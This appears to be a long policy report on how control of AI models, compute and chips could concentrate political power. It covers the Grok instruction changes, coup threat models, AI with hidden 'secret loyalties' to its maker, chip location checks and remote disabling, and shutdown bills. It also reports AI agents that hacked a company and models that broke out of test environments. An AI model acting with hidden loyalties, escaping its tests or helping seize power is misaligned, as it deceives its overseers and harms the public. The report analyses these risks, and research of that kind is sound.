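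The owner of a model can change its answers without interrupting the service. Musk's xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to public posts on his social network, X. In February 2025 users found that Grok's standing instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

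On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had often made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation early that morning. The company reversed the change, began publishing the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

In July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok. In its published instructions, xAI now told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI later apologised and said that a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by users. Grok also insulted President Erdoğan, after which a Turkish court blocked access to some of its posts.

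These changes took effect almost at once, but users noticed them just as quickly because the answers were public and often absurd. Less obvious changes can last longer. *The New York Times* asked Grok a set of standard political questions under successive versions of its instructions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right by mid-July, though some on social issues had moved to the left. An owner can evidently shift a model's politics by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, but not very precisely.

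Instructions to an AI on political subjects can be even-handed. On 9 August 2026, Willison (2026) published part of the instructions for Claude, which cover the export controls on its developer, Anthropic. Under these instructions, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and describe the controls fairly without offering an opinion. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and could have used the same few lines to make Claude take its side.

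Governments have also made rules about what models may say, and China's are the most detailed. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, public AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard set out how developers should test their models. They needed at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They also needed at least 500 that it should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. This second set had to include questions on China's political system, so developers couldn't comply by making their models avoid politics altogether.

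The United States has used its position as a customer to set conditions on AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies may show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions or test results, and the order doesn't cover what they offer the public. It could still affect the answers the public gets, because a company may find it cheaper to run one version of its model for everyone.

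### Speed, substitutes and lasting control

Control over a running service had the fastest effect. Anthropic shut down two models in one evening, and a new instruction changed Grok's replies within hours. The controls on gallium, by contrast, lasted for years without affecting users.

Most of the targets found a substitute for the basic service but had more trouble with what they had built around it. Nayara could set up new email accounts in days, but it said the suspension had also cut it off from its own data. Fable 5's users could switch to an older Claude or a competitor's model for most tasks. None of these cases involved a long shutdown of every leading American model, which would have been much harder on customers abroad.

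Courts helped some targets more than others. Nayara got its services back within days of suing, whereas Anthropic was still in court nine months after Hegseth's announcement. A company that depends on a cloud provider can go out of business long before an appeal ends, so getting an order suspended quickly is worth more to it than a good chance of winning years later.

None of these restrictions gave anyone lasting political control of a country. The US government came closest to gaining a lasting advantage, since while Lutnick's order was in force Anthropic agreed to ongoing cooperation. This somewhat resembles Gusinsky's agreement to sell NTV while Russian prosecutors were pursuing him, but that contract also took away his company and restricted what its executives could say. The reported terms of Anthropic's agreement concern security, and the company went on criticising the government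 and suing the Pentagon. China has lasting control over its models' output, but the Communist Party was already in power before it controlled any AI.

### How news reports can mislead

Early reports often exaggerate how much a restriction covers. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Kahn wrote that all defence contractors were required to stop using Anthropic's models, but the formal order covered only their work for the Pentagon. Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which does not establish that the government chose them.

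Some reports are wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* dates the model's return to about 18 June, after six days, but Anthropic's record gives 1 July. Because the Fable order itself is secret, even careful accounts depend on a few people with a stake in it. Almost everything known about the order comes from Anthropic, letters that reporters saw and unnamed officials.

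Cases in which a threat alone made a company comply are the hardest to find. A shutdown that affects millions of people is reported within minutes, but if a company softens its model's answers after a call from a minister, users see nothing unusual and both sides have reason to keep quiet. The terms of Gusinsky's sale became public because he fought it, and Montesinos's bribes in Peru became public because someone took a tape from his office. The known cases of pressure on AI companies therefore probably overrepresent those in which the company resisted.

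## Arguments that control of compute could be captured, and the objections

No government or company has yet used control over AI to gain a lasting hold on a country. Most researchers who worry about this are thinking of more capable systems that could do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees every ruler depends on. They argue from history and hypothetical scenarios because they have no real cases to study.

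### Rulers who no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Their argument has three premises.

1. Even dictators need many people to cooperate with them, and those people can refuse, strike or talk to journalists.
2. AI that outperforms top human experts, together with robots, could do those people's work, and its designers could make it obey one person.
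3. A few executives or officials could become the only people with access to the strongest systems.

If all three are true, a small group could take power, or keep it, without persuading anyone else to help.

Historical cases support the first premise. The Soviet plotters of 1991 gave up because they expected their troops to disobey. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. In Peru, Montesinos lost control after his bookkeeper took a tape from his office, which an AI bookkeeper loyal only to him would not have done.

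Disobedience has also mattered in war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how Arkhipov, a Soviet officer, talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of such weapons could disobey in this way. But people often obey too, as Montesinos's network did for years before one member took the tape.

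For the second premise to hold, an army or ministry would have to adopt capable machines, and someone would have to build them to obey a leader's orders even when those orders break the law. Forethought expects resistance to this but gives reasons why it might fail. Armies compete with foreign rivals, emergencies shorten safety reviews, and a president who is legally commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that robots should obey presidential orders. The army wouldn't have to replace all its soldiers, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Still, a company could own every accelerator in a country without any army or ministry agreeing to use its systems.

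The third premise is a forecast. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research and extends the leader's advantage, and as governments merge projects for security. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Many organisations still release frontier models, however.

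### Control without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that power could become just as concentrated without anyone seizing it. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes three processes that could reinforce one another: power grabs, growing wealth inequality, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening.

In her invented example, an AI company called Apex plans a merger that would give it 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal fails after a government council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if the merger doesn't go through. AI assistants tell citizens who ask about the merger that it serves the national interest.

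Hadshar described another version to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. In it, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and voters without jobs support whoever promises them the largest payments. A small group of company owners decides foreign policy and investment. Qureshi doubted that people would give up political rights they had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would keep the vote, but expected it to decide much less.

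Almost everyone would lose from such an arrangement, including many people who are now rich and powerful, so one would expect them to unite against it. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection, but replies that they might not understand in time what was happening, especially if AI progress were very fast or someone was hiding it. In Svolik's account, a ruler's allies face the same problem when they can't tell whether the ruler is acting against them. Hadshar also lists developments that would help people resist, such as competition that keeps good models in many hands and AI tools that help large groups coordinate.

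*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent loss of power, and that anyone predicting such a loss must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Hungary shows why this is hard to do. In the AXRP interview, Davidson called it perhaps the best recent example of a leader gradually removing checks on his power, but voters removed that leader, Orbán, in April 2026. Davidson could answer that Orbán still depended on officials and police who would probably have refused to keep him in office after a clear defeat. That answer would support a prediction of permanent loss only for a future government that had replaced most of those officials and police.

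On permanence, Hadshar told Qureshi that rivals helped bring down earlier tyrannies. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A single world power would have no such rivals. Alternatively, several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world between them, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

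Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), worry about the wealth and political influence that companies already have. They describe how officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data centre. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Campaign groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI also spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the AI safety debate in a congressional primary in New York.

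These examples show that AI companies can prevail over a small town and fund a national debate, but not that their money decided an election. Companies that spend against each other also aren't acting as a single ruler. Schneier and Sanders dismiss talk of superintelligence as a kind of marketing, whereas Forethought's argument depends on AI that surpasses human experts. If Schneier and Sanders are right about the technology, the danger looks more like the one Russia faced in the 1990s, when Berezovsky and Gusinsky turned their television channels against the government. That was damaging, but the next president was able to drive both men out.

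### Three levers and their counterparts

Television, energy revenue and the appointment of governors each have a rough counterpart in AI. A ruler would need to control a different number of suppliers for each.

| Classic lever | Counterpart in AI | Suppliers the ruler needs |
|---|---|---|
| National television | Companies that serve models to the public | All, to keep a fact out of every assistant; one popular assistant, to slant many people's answers |
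| Energy revenue | Taxes or profits from AI | Those that earn most of the country's AI income |
| Appointing governors | Choosing who runs AI companies, cloud providers and their regulators | One, if the state merges the leading projects or one agency can stop them all; otherwise most |

### Television and model serving

Montesinos had to pay every large television channel, but an independent AI assistant threatens a ruler less than an independent channel does, because it answers one person at a time. A ruler could gain something by controlling only the most popular assistant. The gain might be small, since the covert chatbot moved opinion by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks.

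Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that journalists and judges could be more important checks on power than the general public, and that they will need AI to keep up with the volume of information. If every judge on a supreme court used the same assistant to summarise evidence, whoever controlled that assistant could influence the whole court without controlling any other AI supplier. Television never offered this kind of influence, because its power came from reaching nearly everyone.

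Qureshi asked why people would believe what a powerful company's AI told them about powerful people. Hadshar replied that they might stop using assistants that became obviously unreliable, but she was more worried about slightly biased ones, since users would have no clear reason to give them up. Institutions can reduce this risk by comparing answers from several suppliers. The Pentagon, for example, had agreements with eight companies by May 2026. But comparison doesn't help if the models share a bias.

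### Oil money and AI money

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the theory of the resource curse to AI. Governments and companies invest in people partly because people's work earns them money. A government that needs tax from workers, for example, has a reason to build schools and roads. If AI does the work instead, the money comes from the companies that own AI and this reason disappears, as it may in a country that gets its income from oil. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because a country can't run out of AI, and because oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

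Venezuela illustrates the last difference. When Chávez dismissed the strikers at the state oil company, the company lost much of its expertise. Forethought warns that a government with capable enough AI could replace strikers without that loss.

The comparison leaves out who would have power over whom. In the earlier invented example, a government with $80 billion from oil and $20 billion from taxes could lose only $8 billion to angry taxpayers. If five AI companies provided the $80 billion in equal shares instead, any one of them could cost the government $16 billion by moving abroad, twice as much as all the taxpayers together. The government would have less reason to please voters but more reason to please the companies. This is closer to the fears of Hadshar and of Schneier and Sanders than to Putin's Russia, unless the state owned the companies or could stop them from leaving.

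A ruler who wanted AI to fund the government as oil does in some countries would need to control only the AI companies that earn most of the income. The ruler would also have to be able to collect that income. Oil wells can't move, but a company can build its next data centre in another country. A country with no AI companies of its own may lose tax revenue as foreign AI replaces its workers. Governments are still far from depending on AI for revenue. In 2022, all corporate taxes provided about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Epoch AI reports that the largest data-centre owners now spend most of their operating profits on building more capacity.

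The resource curse varies a great deal between countries. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil while most of their citizens are in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand.

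The scholars who made this comparison think rulers share resource wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it. Their economic argument therefore depends partly on Forethought's argument about soldiers and police, because a government that still needs people to put down protests has a reason to keep them content.

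*The Intelligence Curse* cites Norway as evidence that good institutions can prevent the curse it describes. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways.

Starting conditions seem to matter. Princeton University describes a model in which regions with more education and stronger social ties before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse, though economic shocks can still push a diversified region into dependence. This is consistent with evidence that oil has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. By analogy, AI revenue would be most dangerous where a leader had already weakened parliament and the courts.

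### Governors and executives

The law let Putin choose governors, but few democratic leaders can dismiss the head of a private AI company. They might instead gain control through shares or threats, as happened at Gazprom. A government could also merge the most advanced AI work into one project, which it could then control by appointing the project's head. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has already called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

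The overseers might be easier to capture. One agency can bind several companies, as the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests, and a president usually appoints the agency's head. But the agency needs legal authority, or companies willing to comply without it. Blocking a model's release is also easier than making a company's engineers build a biased model.

Loyal appointees have drawbacks. Governors sent from Moscow often lacked the local networks that won votes, and an AI company whose head was chosen for political reasons might lose its best researchers to competitors. Forethought would answer that AI will eventually do the research, so executives won't need those researchers. Until then, the staff have some leverage, at least if enough of them would leave together.

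The analogy with governors also fails on votes, because a governor could get factory directors and teachers to mobilise voters, whereas the head of a cloud provider commands few such people. Schneier and Sanders point out that data centres create very few jobs. AI might help a ruler more by replacing officials. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies that are supposed to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It also argues that cheap AI labour would let governments use legal powers that they now neglect for lack of staff, including against selected opponents. Turkey's tax authorities needed inspectors to pursue the Doğan group, but with AI they might be able to examine every media owner's accounts.

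Companies could also capture the state. Forethought calls one version of this "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve a ministry or army but actually serves an executive of the company that made it. In 2025 Forethought thought that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to hide in a prominent model. It expected both deception and detection to improve. A ministry that relied on one supplier would be the most exposed, because that company could mislead the whole institution.

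### How many companies would have to refuse?

Suppose a government wants to deny AI services to 10 million people, perhaps the supporters of an opposition party or the population of a small country. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the five largest owners, which are rounded here. This example assumes that all this compute is equally good for serving models, that each company's refusal covers everything it owns, that Chinese companies own 5 per cent, and that every other owner has 1 per cent.

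| Share of the world's compute denied | Companies that must refuse |
|---|---|
| Half | Three: Google (25%), Microsoft (17.5%) and Amazon (12.5%) |
| 70% | Five: the same three, with Meta (11.25%) and Oracle (5%) |
| 80% | Those five and nine smaller owners |
| 95% | Every owner outside China, about 29 companies |

Three companies can therefore withhold half of the world's compute, but this would hardly affect the 10 million people, because they need so little of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, used roughly half of its compute to serve models, and had around a billion users. Each H100-equivalent used to serve models thus supported about 1,150 users, so 10 million people would need about 8,700. Even if the owners of 95 per cent of the world's compute refused to supply them, the remaining owners would have 115 times that amount.

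These people also need a willing provider with spare machines. The estimate assumes ordinary use of an assistant. If they ran AI agents that needed a hundred times as much compute, they would require 870,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese companies would have to give them 87 per cent of all the compute they owned, which is hardly realistic. Denying people compute therefore becomes easier as they depend on AI for larger tasks.

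The number of companies that would have to refuse also depends on which models are good enough. If the group could only use models from the five leading developers in Epoch's estimates, five refusals would suffice, even if cloud providers were willing to help. If open-weight models were good enough, almost every owner of spare accelerators would have to refuse. Schneier and Sanders point out that enthusiasts already shrink such models to run on their own computers, and that Apple and Google support models that run directly on phones. A government could not stop either practice by giving orders to cloud providers.

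The five largest owners of compute and the five leading developers are all American, so a single enforceable American law could cover 71 per cent of the compute and all the leading closed models. People abroad could still use Chinese providers or buy their own accelerators. People in the United States could do the same unless the government also blocked foreign services and seized or disabled private machines, which would be much harder to do quietly.

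Refusing to sell compute to a customer can also be expensive for a company. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for compute in the Colossus data centres. A ruler who wanted the owner to cut off such a large customer would have to make up the loss or threaten something worse. A binding order would cost the government much less, if the courts upheld it.

### Denying AI and ruling through it

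A ruler who can deny people AI can't necessarily make anyone obey. Cutting off an opposition party would slow its work, but its members could still campaign, and soldiers could still refuse orders. To rule through AI, a government needs systems that do the work of people who might refuse, and institutions willing to adopt them.

Having many suppliers makes it hard to deny anyone AI but does little to prevent this second kind of power. A government that wants AI for mass surveillance, like anyone else who wants AI, needs only one company to agree to provide it. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon, because competitors agreed to "all lawful" uses. The law still limits what the Pentagon may do with their models, but this works only if courts can enforce it.

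Forethought's third premise combines the two kinds of power. It requires that the ruler have one excellent system and that rivals have nothing comparable. Open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones would normally be good enough for an opposition party or a newspaper. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Whether an older model is good enough therefore depends on how fast AI is improving, which is one of the main points on which Forethought disagrees with Schneier and Sanders.

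Foreign suppliers are another obstacle, but one that would take effect slowly. No country makes everything needed to produce an advanced chip, so the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan could refuse to supply a government that had seized power illegally. Most of the accelerators already in the country it controlled would keep working for years, far longer than a coup takes. But a regime that used AI in place of soldiers and officials would eventually need new chips, and the suppliers could then demand concessions.

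Courts and employees can act sooner, but Forethought argues, in part, that AI would weaken them too. A judge's order takes effect because officials carry it out. If AI systems did that work, the order would take effect only if someone had built them to obey courts even when the president told them not to. People still run the ministries, armies and data centres, and a leader who wanted to replace them would first need help from many of them.

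## Proposed safeguards and the control they themselves concentrate

A safeguard against the capture of AI usually gives somebody a new power, such as the power to inspect a company's models, choose who may use them or switch them off. Anyone who captured the safeguard would gain that power.

### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that no single company can mislead or disable a whole institution. Suppose a ministry puts each question to three assistants and follows the majority, and each assistant has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the same hidden bias. If the biases are independent, the chance that at least two assistants are biased is 2.8 per cent. If any bias would come from a source common to all three, the chance is still 10 per cent. The assistants may also share a cloud provider, as Marciniak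 warns of competing models, and a failure there could stop all three.

A ministry that uses several AI suppliers has to pay for each system and trust more companies with its data. Its purchasing office also gains the power to decide which companies qualify. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies are the clearest precedent, though having other suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic and its limits on surveillance.

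### Access for courts, parliaments and opposition parties

Forethought also wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. It wants governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A parliamentary committee could then check a ministry's forecasts with its own model, and no small group would have sole access to the strongest systems.

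Wider access gives more people the chance to steal or misuse a dangerous model. Hadshar notes that a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help coup plotters. Someone must also decide who gets access. In the restricted releases of June 2026, companies and officials decided, and most early users were businesses and infrastructure operators. A law could instead entitle the government and the opposition to the same model on the same day. Both would still need to run it on machines they trusted, or the supplier could read their questions.

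### Public compute

Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academics often rely on partnerships with these companies, which influences what the academics study. Marciniak argues that universities need enough public computing capacity to test companies' claims independently. Public computers could also run open-weight models for a court or newspaper that private cloud companies had refused to serve.

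Some public compute already exists. Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. At the earlier estimate of about 1,150 users for each H100-equivalent, it could serve roughly 6 million people if it did nothing else. But public machines are expensive and soon fall behind new ones, and whoever allocates time on them can turn critics away. The public broadcasters in Hungary and Poland show how easily a government can take over an institution it funds. Shared ownership makes such a takeover harder. European countries jointly own some supercomputers through EuroHPC, so no single government controls the whole network.

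### Open weights

Open-weight release has a long record of use, and it creates less new central control than the other safeguards. The developer can't recall or secretly change copies people have downloaded, though it can decline to publish the next model. A hidden loyalty trained into the model would remain in every copy, although outsiders could examine the weights for it.

That permanence is also the main drawback. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that nobody can make users install a safety fix, and that users can remove or forge the records of a model's origin. If a published model turned out to help people make weapons, a government could do little about the copies already released.

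### Checking where a chip is

Export controls work mainly at the point of sale, but a buyer may then send the chips elsewhere. Chip-level controls would build some of the enforcement into the hardware. Ansari's April 2026 study rates the feasibility of 20 such mechanisms and related controls, some of which regulators could use now.

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the chip's distance d in kilometres must satisfy

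d ≤ 300t / 2,

where t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network could have delayed it. Someone who extracted the secret key could also answer from another place. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

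The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a clause that would impose this requirement within 180 days. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

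Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 of its data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use the tool (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The Senate had already added the Chip Security Act to its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

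If foreign suppliers refused to sell chips to a government that had seized power illegally, location checks could help them enforce that refusal by revealing chips that reached it through another country. The checks would also produce a record of who has chips and where, which could help a government seize an opponent's machines. Ansari cites a warning that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries.

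### Switching a chip off

The Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

In the designs Ansari describes, a regulator signs a digital licence that allows a chip to do a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature against a key built into it at the factory and counts down its allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down unless a new licence arrives. One design spreads up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs. 10,000 circuits of about 40,000 transistors each would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, or 0.5 per cent. Another design cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

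These controls could make a treaty on AI easier to enforce. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit the size of their training runs, but each expects the other to cheat. Inspectors can visit data centres but can't watch every machine constantly. Chips that measured their own work and stopped at the agreed limit would give both countries some assurance without revealing their models. If the operators of a dangerous system refused to shut it down, it would stop when its licence expired. Licence expiry could also stop the machines of a regime that had used AI to take power.

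This speed makes remote disabling dangerous in the wrong hands. The country in the earlier example, which could buy no new accelerators, still had 73 per cent of its capacity working after three years. If its chips needed a new licence every 30 days, all of them could stop within a month. The regulator could cause this without issuing an order, by failing to renew the licences. To get the chips running again, a court would have to make the regulator sign new licences, and a foreign customer might have no court to ask.

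Ansari warns that remote disabling and location-based locking would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, control of a critical layer of infrastructure. Countries that import chips would probably resist, and better engineering would not remove their objection. The study contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent but cannot disable them remotely.

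One proposal would divide the power by requiring several governments to sign each licence. If k of n governments must sign, then any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Raising k therefore makes it harder for a small group to approve a licence but easier for one to block it. With five governments, if three must sign, it takes three refusals to block a licence, but if all five must sign, it takes only one.

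| Signatures needed | Governments that can stop the chips by refusing | Governments that can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any one | All five together |
| 3 | Any three | Any three |
| 1 | All five together | Any one |

If all five governments must sign, any one of them can hold up every chip in the scheme by refusing. If one signature is enough, nobody can easily abuse the switch, but a government that breaks the treaty can license its own chips. Requiring three signatures avoids both problems unless three of the governments are close allies. Ansari notes that no one has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

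On-chip controls aren't ready either. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The study projects that chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough to impose them until between 2032 and 2036. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but a switch would have to be far more secure to withstand a hostile government. A state could tamper with individual chips in a laboratory, though probably not with thousands of them. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would affect every chip in a production run, and might let an intruder disable them all.

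### Rules for withdrawing a model

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a private letter with a doubtful legal basis. Clear rules on who may order a shutdown, with notice and court review, would protect companies and users from arbitrary orders. They would also slow shutdowns, and the delay could be serious if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

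| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a model's release; limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December 2026) | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

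Supporters of regulation argue that companies can't be left to police themselves. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face in summer 2026. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited models that had broken out of test environments when she called for "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A regulator that examined models before companies used them internally could also make it harder for executives to secretly keep a powerful system for themselves.

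The MONITOR Act would make abuse easier by requiring approval for every advanced model, because a regulator could hold a model back by delaying its answer, much as it could with a chip licence. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could limit how fast a company's models improve, and an official might apply a tighter limit to a company that had criticised the president. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

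*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in its original July text, requires the commerce secretary to give written reasons for an emergency order. The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk and state what would end the order. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the Canary Institute's blog, a catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The government carries the burden of proof at a fast-track hearing. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

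The secretary would have had to justify the Fable order much more fully under these rules. But an emergency order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and the whole 19-day shutdown would have fallen within the first 45 days. Under the July text, the secretary can also restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons". That could spare ordinary users a total shutdown, but a secretary could also use it to keep a model from political opponents. The requirement to show a catastrophic risk would be the main protection against this.

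Stricter limits on the government also have a drawback. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft law Anthropic circulated would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The June order had targeted Anthropic, so the company had its own reasons to want a weaker regulator.

None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a captured federal regulator couldn't remove a state's protections by itself. But states can add restrictions more easily than they can lift a federal ban, so state laws would do little to protect a company that the federal government has silenced. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and anyone who gained control of a developer could also use it.

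### Outside audits

Auditors could check AI models for hidden loyalties or instructions that ordinary users can't see. But Hatheway points out that auditors often need data and computing power that AI companies control. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, who can withdraw their cooperation.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers and forbid them to tie the auditor's pay to the result. The largest, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. That organisation would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. These checks concern catastrophes, so an auditor could approve a model that quietly left a minister's corruption case out of its answers.

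Auditing gives power to whoever licenses the auditors, and a government could license only friendly ones. The companies might also influence auditors who depend on them for work. The July text would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on the auditors' independence. But it would protect licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

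The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments instead. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, objected that a company that takes safety seriously can fall behind competitors that don't. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A voluntary accord needs no new licensing agency but, like the request over GPT-5.6, it gives companies no order to appeal. If officials informally said which auditors they preferred, they could gain influence over the companies without a change in the law.

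### Who checks the overseers

A safeguard against one powerful group can remove a check on another. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which could stop an executive from planning a coup. But a well-meaning company might have hidden a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and the same audit would remove that protection. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their power.

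Dividing the powers among separate bodies would help limit this concentration of control. For example, one body could license auditors, another could order a shutdown and a court could review the order. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives much of this work to one department. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs the system, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and could issue an emergency order without that official's agreement. By contrast, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

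An overseer also needs protection from the people it investigates. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts two American bodies that investigate failures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by law, has investigated accidents for about sixty years under presidents of both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under an executive order in 2022, had no power to demand evidence. The government dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a major intrusion into American telephone networks.

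Employees can expose a captured company or regulator even when its official overseers do nothing. Montesinos's bookkeeper did this in Peru. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry. The July text let employees report incidents confidentially but dropped those protections, so a company could still fire an employee if it found out who had reported it.
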